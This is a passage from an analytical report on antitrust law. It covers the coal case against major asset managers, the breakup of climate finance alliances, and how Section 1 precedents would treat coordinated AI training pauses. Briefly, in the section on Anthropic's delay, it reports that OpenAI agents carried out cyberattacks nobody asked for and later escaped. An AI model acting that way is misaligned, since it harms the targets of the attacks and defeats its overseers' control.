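The starting year also makes a large difference. American coal output fell from 706 million tons in 2019 to 535.6 million in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for energy, and then recovered to 594.8 million in 2022. Output in 2022 was therefore about 16 percent lower than in 2019, the starting year the states prefer, and about 11 percent higher than in 2020, the one the managers prefer. The states have the better argument, because 2020 was an unusual year. But the national fall of 16 percent is fairly close to the 19.2 percent fall they allege in thermal coal output from the companies in the case. The comparison is rough, because the national total includes those companies' output and also coal for steelmaking.

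The states' best evidence is that private companies in the Powder River Basin expanded while their publicly traded competitors contracted. Both groups faced falling demand and unreliable trains, so neither problem easily explains the difference. But a court would want to know how much coal the private companies mined, whether they had bought mines from their competitors and whether they had longer contracts with railways before it blamed the managers. The private companies might also have been more willing to invest in an industry that stock market investors had good financial reasons to avoid.

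### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard left the case on 26 February 2026. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and expressly denied that it had done anything unlawful. It also accepted what the settlement calls "Passivity Commitments", which last five years and govern how it votes and deals with companies on behalf of its American funds. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard promised to:

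- vote and talk to companies solely to seek the best long-term investment returns for each fund's investors
- refrain from urging any company to take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions
- stay out of organizations that advocate specific output or emissions targets, or that require members to commit to climate objectives
- withdraw from the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network
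- never sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company act in a certain way
- make reasonable efforts to let its funds' investors choose how their shares are voted

The promise about selling shares extends beyond coal and the climate. According to *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Vanguard also agreed not to oppose directors, or threaten to, in order to change a company's environmental or social conduct. The centre supports such pressure and regards votes against directors as one of the most effective things a shareholder can do.

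Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the settlement historic, while the law firm Ropes & Gray thought Vanguard had agreed only to what was already normal in the industry. Ropes & Gray's view is plausible, because American asset managers had been abandoning climate alliances and environmental votes for several years. The payment is also poor evidence of how strong the case was. Shared equally among 13 states, it comes to about $2.3 million each, and a company might pay that much to avoid years of litigation and the risk of treble damages.

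The most useful term for the states may be Vanguard's promise to hand over certain evidence. The states had only narrowly persuaded the judge of a conspiracy, and they had no document showing that the managers had agreed to anything. Vanguard's records could include such a document, or they could show that the three companies reached similar decisions separately.

### The remaining defendants

BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. They answered a second amended complaint on 6 March 2026 and ten days later asked the judge to throw out a large part of the case. They argue that claims on behalf of electricity buyers are too far removed from coal. In their May 2026 brief, quoted by Law360, they write that the alleged chain of harm "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties". Households buy electricity from suppliers that may also use gas, wind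 and nuclear power, at prices that a state regulator may control.

The motion relies on a Supreme Court limit on federal antitrust damages. The best-known such limit comes from *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), which generally lets only direct buyers recover damages under federal law, partly because courts find it hard to trace an overcharge passed from one buyer to the next. The states opposed the motion in April. By late November 2026 the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on it, but the database also omits the managers' May brief, so it may also be missing a ruling.

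In September 2026, a court dismissed a case with the opposite politics because of a similar problem. Michigan had accused oil companies of raising consumer prices by colluding to delay the change to cleaner energy. The court was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused the overcharges, according to *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026). That decision does not bind the judge in Texas, and the coal states can point to a more specific product and to measured changes in its price and output.

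Even a complete victory for the managers on the March motion would not end the Texas case, because *Illinois Brick* limits damages but does not stop a state from seeking an injunction. The states have asked the court to make the managers sell their coal shares, if necessary, to prevent them from using the shares to restrict output. BlackRock objects that a forced sale would undermine the Trump administration's goal of American energy independence, according to US SIF's *Judge Upholds Climate Antitrust Case vs. Top Asset Giants*. A sale could also leave coal companies with fewer willing investors and less money to expand, although the states are suing to get more coal produced.

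The NYU Stern centre expects that if the states win at trial, BlackRock and State Street will win on appeal, most likely by arguing that the First Amendment protects investors who express their beliefs through votes and discussions with companies. This argument is strongest for a manager who decides alone how to vote, and weaker for a joint plan to restrict output, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the Washington lawyers who refused new cases until the city raised their fees. An appeal court might therefore still have to decide whether the managers agreed on anything.

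## What legal and political pressure did to climate coalitions

All three asset managers in *Texas v. BlackRock* had left or scaled back their membership of climate alliances before the judge first ruled in August 2025. Dozens of other financial companies had done the same, although no court had found that any alliance broke antitrust law. If the threat of a lawsuit drove them out, antitrust law could also deter AI developers from cooperation that a court would have allowed.

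Antitrust law was only one of several pressures on coalition members, who also faced hostile state governments, a change of president, high profits in fossil fuels and rising costs of membership.

### What the members promised

Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative worked largely through the shares their members held in other companies, while the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance dealt with the insurance and loans their members sold. An insurer that stops covering oil wells sells less insurance to oil companies, so insurers who jointly promise to do this come closer to restricting output than investors who jointly promise to lobby another company's directors.

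The sizes in the table come from the House Judiciary Committee's *Climate Control* (2024) for Climate Action 100+, from Net Zero Investor for the asset managers, from Sheehan's *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023) for the insurers, and from AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) for the banks.

| Alliance | Main promise | Size at or near its peak | Latest known state |
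|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+ (2017) | Press companies to disclose their emissions, halve them by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050 | More than 700 investors with close to $68 trillion | Operating with hundreds of signatories in February 2024 |
| Net Zero Asset Managers (2020) | Support net zero emissions by 2050 | More than 325 managers with $57.5 trillion | Suspended in January 2025 and relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 signatories |
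| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (2021) | Bring the emissions of the business they insure to net zero by 2050 | 30 insurers with about 15 percent of world premiums | Closed in April 2024, and a United Nations forum took its place |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) | Align lending and investment with net zero by 2050 | Nearly 150 banks | Closed in October 2025, leaving its guidance available |

The banks also had 18 months after joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner, according to Gentile's *Assessing the impact of joining the NZBA on banks' bond spreads*.

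### The insurers leave

The insurers' alliance broke up first. On 15 May 2023 the attorneys general of 23 states wrote to its members, asking for documents and threatening legal action. The states suspected that the alliance's requirements violated antitrust law and laws that forbid insurers to change their terms for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. In announcing the letter, the Utah Attorney General (2023) blamed "horizontal agreements" for higher prices. By 2 June, 12 of the 28 members had left, according to Insurance Journal's *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023).

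Munich Re, a founding member, quit on 31 March, and Zurich also left before the states sent their letter, so the letter can't explain the earliest departures. Munich Re said it wanted to avoid "material antitrust risks", given how much of the insurance market the members represented. Their 15 percent share of world premiums was below the 20 percent limit of the safety zone in the federal guidelines then in force, but their share of a narrower market, such as reinsurance, may have been much larger.

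Munich Re stayed in a separate net-zero alliance of asset owners, where it considered the antitrust risk "significantly lower" because of the members' share of global assets. The company faced much the same politics in both alliances, so its decision to leave only the one where it saw more antitrust risk is some of the best evidence that antitrust law itself influenced a member.

Antitrust law alone seems a weaker explanation for the later departures. The attorneys general had also sent threats and requests for information to the banks' and asset managers' alliances, but those alliances lost few members at the time. Two people in the insurance industry and a former regulator attributed the difference to the states' power over insurers. States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States, while federal agencies are the main overseers of large banks and asset managers. Most of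 the insurers that left had sizeable American businesses, so they had more to fear from a hostile state than from a lawsuit.

Some insurers left even though their lawyers had assured them they were not violating American antitrust law. Others left despite having very little business in the United States. Of the 15 that had left by early June, only Munich Re had publicly explained why.

Former California insurance commissioner Dave Jones thought the antitrust accusations had no merit. He also asked how much the insurers had gained from membership, and expected the alliance's end to have little effect on their climate work. On the day it left the alliance, the French insurer SCOR announced new limits on insuring gas fields and Arctic drilling.

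### The House investigation and the asset managers

The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, investigated the investors. It subpoenaed BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, along with ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders on how to vote. It also subpoenaed the non-profits Ceres and As You Sow, the small activist investor Arjuna, and the umbrella body for the net-zero alliances. By June 2024 the committee had more than 2.5 million pages of non-public information.

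The committee's staff concluded that a "climate cartel" had agreed to force American companies to cut their emissions. In their account, members first asked for disclosure, then for reductions, and then for ways to hold directors to their promises. If private talks failed, investors proposed shareholder resolutions and finally tried to replace directors. The staff argued that decarbonization "necessarily reduces output and increases prices".

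Cutting emissions doesn't necessarily mean cutting output. A steelmaker can buy cleaner electricity and still make as much steel. The staff had a better example in a Climate Action 100+ strategy for aviation, which they quote as calling for a cap on air travel at 2019 levels. An agreement to press airlines to fly less would be much closer to an output restriction than an agreement to ask for emissions reports.

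The committee's Democratic staff responded the same day with *Unsustainable and Unoriginal* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2024), whose subtitle calls the antitrust theory "bogus". A congressional committee cannot find a company liable, and nobody had yet brought an antitrust suit against a climate coalition of companies, according to West Hawaii Today's *US House committee report finds Wall Street colluded to curb emissions* (2024). In December 2024 the committee's Republicans published a second report, about investors' campaign against ExxonMobil directors (Dumain, *GOP*, 2024).

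The committee claimed that its "aggressive oversight" had led members to leave Climate Action 100+. On 15 February 2024, the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street quit, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. The bond manager PIMCO and the fund manager Invesco had also quit by 1 March. The timing is consistent with the committee's claim, since it had sent its subpoenas between June and December 2023. But the committee overstated the result by counting BlackRock as a withdrawal, when Climate Action 100+ (2024) confirmed only a transfer. JPMorgan and State Street together managed about $6.8 trillion, roughly half of the nearly $14 trillion for which the committee took credit.

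The companies gave different reasons. JPMorgan said it could now do this work with its own staff, while State Street and BlackRock objected to the second phase of Climate Action 100+, according to Cadwalader's *Key Members Leave Climate Alliance* (2024). The coalition had asked signatories to take stronger action over companies that lagged behind, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). State Street said this would be inconsistent with its "independent approach". It may have objected on principle, but an antitrust lawyer would have recommended the same wording. JPMorgan left on the same day as State Street, although State Street is on the committee's list of nine subpoenaed organizations and JPMorgan is not.

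Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022, citing its need for independence. BlackRock followed on 9 January 2025, about six weeks after Texas and the other states sued. In a letter to clients, BlackRock wrote that membership of some climate organizations had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". BlackRock did not say that it expected to lose a case. Inquiries burden even a company that has done nothing wrong, because it has to search its files and pay its lawyers.

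The initiative suspended its work that month. It also removed its commitment statement and list of signatories from its website, according to Ropes & Gray.

### The banks leave after the election

Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By early January, six of the largest American banks had left, according to Utility Dive. Canada's biggest lenders and Australia's Macquarie followed. HSBC then became the first major British or European bank to leave, Stone reported in *'This isn't just about one bank'*.

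Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, took credit when Wells Fargo left its climate coalition, according to S&P Global. None of the large American banks gave an official reason for leaving, according to e-mc2.gr's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*. Singapore Law Watch attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits. Republican politicians had also suggested that members could lose state business, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures*. A bank that manages a state's bond sales could lose those fees immediately, while an antitrust suit might take ten years.

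The alliance loosened its requirements in 2025, but members kept leaving. It paused its work in August, and on 3 October the remaining members voted to close it.

### Shared targets and individual choice

The redesigned groups leave more decisions to each member. At its relaunch, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (2026) described itself as a place for managers to publish their own commitments and said that signatories "independently set targets". It cut the actions it asks of them from ten to seven. The new statement no longer mentions reaching net zero by 2050 and acknowledges that members can act only as far as their clients and governments allow, according to ESG Dive.

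The UN Environment Programme replaced the insurers' alliance with a forum that develops voluntary targets. According to UNEP FI (2024), 19 insurers joined at launch, and the forum consults separate groups of regulators and civil society organizations. Lawyers from three international firms advise it. The UN chairs the forum, whereas an insurer, Axa, had chaired the alliance. Butch Bacani, the forum's chair, told S&P Global that the alliance had complied with antitrust rules but that the new design was an "even safer space". Munich Re, Swiss Re, Axa, Allianz and Zurich did not join at launch.

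The choice between shared targets and individual discretion does not by itself explain which groups survived. The insurers' alliance had already let each member choose its own targets and decide how to meet them, although it set a deadline and required every member to have targets. New members of the alliances also signed a promise not to disclose competitively sensitive information, according to S&P Global. These precautions did not stop the attorneys general. The banking alliance closed even after becoming more flexible, while Climate Action 100+ kept hundreds of members after asking them to do more.

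Who joined the relaunched initiative may matter as much as its wording. Few American managers returned, and BlackRock and Vanguard stayed away. State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington take part through European or British entities, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). The initiative has survived mainly where American politicians have less influence.

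### Carmakers and truck makers

Antitrust pressure does not always break up an agreement. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet tougher emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. By early September the Justice Department had opened an antitrust inquiry (Fortune, 2019). According to PYMNTS, officials asked whether the carmakers had first agreed among themselves on the outlines of the deal.

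The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). It published no explanation. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, suspected political interference. In a letter to the department's inspector general, Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) described the department's answers about the inquiry as ranging "from incomplete to misleading". The deal outlasted the inquiry, and the carmakers signed binding versions of it that August. Leaving the deal would not have freed them from California's authority under the Clean Air Act, which the state had long used to set stricter standards than the federal ones.

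The truck makers gave way in July 2023, when Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California's air regulator. The four companies together sell about 99 percent of America's heavy-duty trucks. They promised to follow the state's truck emissions rules, with some modifications, even if a court later decided that California had no authority to make those rules.

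The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) calls this promise the "Dead Hand Provision". Under the state-action doctrine, antitrust law does not forbid restraints that a state imposes, if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it. The FTC thought the partnership might fall outside this protection. If California's rules were void, only a promise among competitors to sell fewer diesel trucks remained. The FTC also objected that all four manufacturers had signed a single document, because one might have tried to enforce it against another. It added that a permanent contract made it harder for California's voters to change the policy.

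In August 2025 the FTC closed its investigation after the manufacturers promised never to enforce the partnership against each other and to sell trucks independently. They also agreed not to sign another deal with a state if the deal fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it, or if it contains a Dead Hand Provision. The FTC did not decide whether the manufacturers had broken the law, and it expressly reserved the right to act later.

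The FTC was only partly responsible for ending the partnership. Two months earlier, Trump had signed congressional resolutions blocking the California rules that the partnership was based on. By then the manufacturers had little reason to defend a promise to sell fewer of their existing trucks. The carmakers had faced a similar accusation when California could still offer them more or threaten them with more.

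### Weighing the causes of the departures

*Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (Levy and Kaplan, 2025) argues that business mattered more than politics in banks' decisions to pull back. Levy and Kaplan interviewed more than 80 executives from financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. Many members had joined the alliances because of pressure from investors, regulators and others, or to protect their reputations. Fossil fuels stayed profitable, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices, and European banks that cut their lending to the industry lost the business to other lenders. The alliances also became more demanding, and activists accused members of hypocrisy if they kept lending. Levy and Kaplan report that major banks' loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

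This explains why members had little reason to stay, but not why so many left at the same times. Energy prices rose in 2022, but the American banks left together in the weeks after the 2024 election. Energy prices also don't explain why many insurers left in 2023 while most banks and asset managers, which faced the same prices, stayed.

The timing of the election doesn't show whether politics or antitrust law led banks to leave, because the election also made federal support for the states' legal theories more likely. The Justice Department and the FTC supported the Texas case six months after the election. A bank that left in December 2024 may have feared a lawsuit, the loss of government business or a hostile president, and its executives didn't have to decide which worried them most.

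Two event studies measured how far banks' share prices moved, beyond what the wider market would predict, when banks joined or left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 percent when they joined. Later arrivals and departures had no significant effect, which they attribute to the alliance's declining credibility. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and also found no significant average effect on the banks that left. However, American banks tended to do better than others when they left, and several departures were followed by share-price losses for the banks that remained.

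Hartanto and colleagues consider their results consistent with banks leaving both to reduce political and legal risk and to save costs. Legal risk could have mattered even though they found no average effect on share prices. Suppose a bank worth $400 billion faced a 5 percent chance of paying $3 billion in trebled damages. Leaving would avoid an expected loss of $150 million, which the bank's lawyers would take seriously. But that is less than 0.04 percent of the bank's value, and its shares might move by 1 percent on an ordinary day, so an event study would almost certainly miss the effect.

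The European part of T. Rowe Price joined the relaunched asset managers' initiative and the American part did not, though both face the same energy prices. American legal and political pressure could explain the difference, but so could client demand. BlackRock says that all of its largest clients in Europe have made net-zero commitments.

Membership may also have been easy to give up because it changed little. NYU Stern's *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* cites research finding that members of the banking alliance neither withdrew from polluting industries nor increased their funding of renewable power. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. If that is right, legal pressure broke up an alliance that had done little to restrain its members' lending. The research also weakens the accusation that the banks had deprived the fossil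 fuel industry of funding.

On this evidence, antitrust threats can break up coordination before a court rules. They have worked best when the state making the threat had other power over a coalition's members, and when members gained little by staying.

### AI coalitions

AI developers have the same reason to leave an agreement that might well be legal. In the example based on Askell and colleagues' formula, two companies without a contract both cut corners and get a payoff of 1 each. With the contract, both are careful and get 3 each. Neither will sign if each expects legal trouble to reduce that payoff by more than 2, even if a court would eventually uphold the contract. Legal trouble includes subpoenas, bad publicity and defending lawsuits that the companies would win. The insurers' experience suggests that a reassuring opinion from their own lawyers may not be enough to keep AI companies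 in an agreement.

A pause among AI developers would be more fragile than a climate alliance. The banking alliance lasted for months after the largest American banks left, because the others could still follow their own targets. If one of four leading developers abandoned a pause, the other three would have to let it take the lead or resume work themselves. A threat aimed at the most nervous developer could therefore end the pause for all of them.

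On the other hand, a developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe has more reason to stay in a coalition than a bank that joined one to protect its reputation. States also have less power over AI developers. Texas can sue an AI company or stop buying its software, but the company does not need an insurance regulator's approval to train a model. The politics are less settled. Republicans led the campaign against the climate alliances, while members of both parties sponsored the July 2026 bill to protect cooperation on AI security.

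The truck case matters more for AI than the banks' departures because the leading developers would be restricting their own products. Developers might try to reduce the antitrust risk of a pause by signing it with California, where several of them are based. The FTC's objections suggest this could fail if all of them signed one document, could enforce it against each other, and promised to follow it even if California had no power to impose it. Those features would also make the pause more credible to its members. A state law that only officials could enforce would be less exposed to the FTC's objections, though Congress could still override it.

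AI companies could copy the asset managers' relaunched initiative by each publishing its own safety limits and reporting whether it kept to them. This would preserve much of the public scrutiny without requiring any company to promise to match another's pace. They could not copy the asset managers' use of foreign subsidiaries. State Street can support a climate initiative in Europe and stay out of it in America, but an AI developer's pause in training would have to apply in both places.

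## When public statements and parallel decisions become an agreement

Publishing separate safety limits protects AI companies from Section 1 only if each company chooses its limits independently. Competitors read each other's announcements, learn from the same accidents and sometimes make similar decisions within days of each other. Three Supreme Court cases, about cigarettes, telephone service and cinema tickets, show how courts decide whether such companies have made an agreement.

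### Following a competitor

In the 1980s Liggett, a struggling American cigarette maker, was selling cheap generic cigarettes when a larger competitor, Brown & Williamson, introduced its own. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling them below cost to force generic prices back up, so that the six companies that dominated the market could keep charging high prices without discussing them. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). The Court described conscious parallelism, in which a few large companies each keep prices high because each expects the others to do the same, and called it "not in itself unlawful".

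Suppose Anthropic stops training for three months, and Google, now less afraid of being overtaken, spends an extra month testing its next model. OpenAI notices and does the same. Subscribers wait longer for better models, as they would under a pact, but nobody has violated Section 1. Courts allow this partly because they could hardly order a company to ignore its competitors.

The Court also thought companies would find such coordination hard to maintain, because they have to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals" that are easy to misread in a changing market. For example, Google cannot tell from outside whether Anthropic has stopped for safety reasons or because it has run short of chips.

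### What a complaint must add to parallel conduct

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned the regional companies that had inherited the old AT&T monopoly's local telephone networks. A 1996 law had opened local service to competition, but the companies mostly stayed out of each other's territories. Subscribers sued, inferring that the companies had agreed not to compete. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because each company, as a former monopolist, could have preferred on its own to leave things as they were. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an earlier agreement, not just parallel conduct that "could just as well be independent action". The Court worried that defendants would otherwise settle weak cases to avoid the cost of searching their files.

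The subscribers in *Twombly* had given no specific time, place or person for the alleged conspiracy. The *Buist* plaintiffs do better, because they name the executives and date most of their statements. But relying on published statements has a disadvantage, because the Court said in *Twombly* that a judge could read the rest of an article the plaintiffs had quoted. The subscribers had quoted a telephone executive's remark that entering a neighbour's territory might be a good way to make quick money, but in the same article he also explained why he thought it was bad business.

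A judge in *Buist* could likewise read all of Amodei's September essay. Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. He presented common limits on AI progress as a separate step that required coordination across the industry, and wrote that some forms of it were "legally challenging, and will require government support". His distinction between unilateral and joint action helps the defendants, but the essay also puts his proposal for common limits in writing.

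Plaintiffs whose complaint satisfies *Twombly* must still prove an agreement. Under *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite Service* (1984), they need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Public statements that are equally consistent with an agreement and with independent decisions would not be enough.

### Plus factors and central parties

Courts use the term "plus factors" for facts that, together with parallel conduct, make an agreement more likely. The most useful is usually conduct that would have hurt a company unless its competitors did the same. Others include a shared motive, a sudden break with past practice, and private contact shortly before the change. The judge in the coal case reasoned this way when he inferred a possible agreement among the asset managers.

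The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, applied the test strictly in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Guitar Center, a large American retailer, had pressed several guitar makers to stop dealers from advertising below a minimum price. The makers adopted similar policies over several years and attended the same trade association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because each maker had its own reason to please a large customer. It also held that attending meetings where people exchange information and advocate strategies does not suggest an illegal agreement.

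The buyers had alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a central party. Guitar Center was the hub and its dealings with each maker were the spokes, but the buyers could not show a rim, meaning an agreement among the makers.

The FTC showed an agreement in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000. Toys "R" Us had persuaded leading toy manufacturers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, a fast-growing group of discount stores. The manufacturers did not want to lose those sales unless their competitors lost them too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had made a horizontal agreement.

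### Accepting a common invitation

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the best precedent for the *Buist* plaintiffs. In 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight as addressees on each letter. He wanted them to require other cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for films his chains had already shown, and not to show those films in double features. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had discussed his terms with each other.

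The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the finding of a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demands. Each risked losing business if it complied alone, but could expect to profit if they all did. The new terms were a drastic change from past practice, and the distributors had not called the senior managers who could have testified that there was no agreement. The Court added that the distributors did not need to have exchanged promises. It was enough that they knew "that concerted action was contemplated and invited" and took part.

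Altman, Musk and Hassabis also knew that their competitors had read Amodei's proposal, and each had a reason to prefer a joint slowdown to slowing down alone. But the Texas letter set out exact terms, which the distributors put into effect, while Amodei proposed a general direction and the others replied that they approved. To rely on *Interstate Circuit*, the plaintiffs would also need to show that the companies took part in the plan, for instance by changing their training schedules.

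### Five steps toward an agreement

No court has applied these cases to an AI pause, so the table gives an application of the cases and not settled law.

| What the companies do | Likely position under Section 1 | Evidence that would strengthen a plaintiff's case |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No agreement | Messages showing that it chose the date after a competitor promised to pause too |
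| A company says it will pause if others do | An offer, but no agreement yet | Specific terms, or a direct approach to named competitors |
| Competitors publicly endorse the idea | Uncertain | Similar changes to their training or release plans soon afterwards, with no separate reason for each |
| Competitors meet and settle the conditions | Probably an agreement, even if nobody signs anything | Drafts, minutes, or reports to each other on compliance |
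| An auditor holds every company to the same trigger | Probably an agreement if each signs because the others do | Contracts that take effect only when competitors sign, or a test result at one company that stops work at another |

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 presents a delay as Anthropic's own decision. The company put off pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

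Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition depends on Anthropic's own work. A condition that OpenAI or Google also wait would have looked much more like an offer to them. In the paragraph on the delay, Amodei mentioned competitors only to show how far six weeks could set Anthropic back, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

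Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that responsible practices would "encourage other companies to match us". He also wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. A company may hope that competitors will copy it, and under *Brooke Group* they may do so.

He also changed how he described the second step of his September plan, which called for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate standards and limits on progress. In November he summarized it as "democratic governments and industry" working together to govern the pace of AI. The *Buist* plaintiffs could argue that he changed the wording because they had sued, but the new wording describes a policy for governments to adopt more than a pact between companies.

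The plaintiffs would probably ask why Anthropic was now willing to slow down alone. In February 2026 it had dropped a pledge not to train models without adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. A company that thinks this in February and delays its next model in November may have learned that its competitors would slow down too. But in September Amodei had given other reasons for slowing down. He cited the recent speed of progress and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

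The more the delay hurts Anthropic, the harder it is to explain without an agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

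These points make it easier to believe that Anthropic acted alone. But Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and Parekh reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. The more Anthropic publicly emphasizes its sacrifice, the more it helps a plaintiff argue that no company would make it alone.

OpenAI has also paused training. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that it had stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It paused again in September after another escape by its agents. The two companies' pauses had different dates, lengths and stated reasons, which makes a common plan less likely. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court mentioned independent responses to a common stimulus as an innocent explanation for parallel conduct. In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to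 act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If several companies followed that advice independently, they would slow down at about the same time without any agreement.

### Conditional offers and public replies

In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to making an offer when Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. An unaccepted offer does not violate Section 1, but the FTC can challenge it as an invitation to collude under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not require an agreement. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that act, so they can't use it to seek treble damages for an invitation alone.

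The FTC used this power against Valassis, one of the two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers. In a 2004 call with investors, Valassis's chief executive described the prices it would offer its competitor's customers and said it would return to cutting prices if the competitor kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC treated the call as an invitation to end a price war, and in 2006 Valassis accepted an order barring it from making such invitations.

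Favaro and Clark's statement is much less specific. It sets no date and names no model or competitor, and its clear public purpose was to persuade governments and researchers to develop ways of verifying a pause. Anthropic would take a greater risk by announcing that it would hold back a particular model until March if OpenAI and Google did the same.

Public replies are harder to classify, but a 2016 decision about airlines shows when they can support a lawsuit. Passengers alleged that the four largest U.S. airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. Their evidence included limits the airlines had actually imposed and executives' public praise for "capacity discipline", the industry's term for not adding flights too quickly. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., let the case continue, and American and Southwest later settled. The *Buist* plaintiffs had little evidence of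 comparable conduct when they sued.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's calls for guardrails on the day of his second essay. Antitrust law allows companies to jointly support regulation, so OpenAI's statement adds little to a case against them. The plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence if OpenAI had postponed its own next model until January and could not explain why.

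Private talks could provide stronger evidence than any public reply. Under the Ninth Circuit's guitar decision, the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss safety would not establish an agreement, but what they said in the meetings could. If one company said it would wait until spring and another answered that it would do the same, a jury could find an agreement.

### A common auditor

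Companies might try to avoid dealing with each other by making separate contracts with an auditor. Felstead discusses a proposal of this kind by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. The auditor tests each company's models for dangerous capabilities, and a company whose model fails stops work on it. The other companies then learn of the failure and stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

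Felstead considers separate contracts with an auditor more defensible than a direct agreement to pause, but notes that one company's failed test still reduces another's output. The auditor is then the hub, as Toys "R" Us was, and the rule that stops every company when one model fails is good evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the companies themselves. That evidence would be strongest if each contract took effect only once the other companies had signed.

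A narrower version would be easier to defend. The auditor could publish its test, offer it to any developer, and stop only the model that failed. Each company would have its own reasons to sign, such as reassuring customers and avoiding lawsuits, even if its competitors refused. However, a competitor with a similar model could carry on until its own model failed.

### Why a credible pause is easier to prove

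Companies have a reason to prefer clear promises that an auditor checks, despite the legal risk. With the payoffs from Askell and colleagues' formula above, a company gains 1 by cutting corners, whatever its competitor does. If the company expects only a 40 percent chance of being caught, a contract with a penalty of 2 will not deter it, because the expected penalty is 0.8. If an auditor raises that chance to 90 percent, the expected penalty rises to 1.8, which is more than the company gains by cutting corners.

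Felstead pointed out that the same arrangements are also evidence of the agreement. The auditor's reports would show whether the companies kept to it. A penalty that a company has paid is even stronger evidence, because a company acting alone would have owed nothing.

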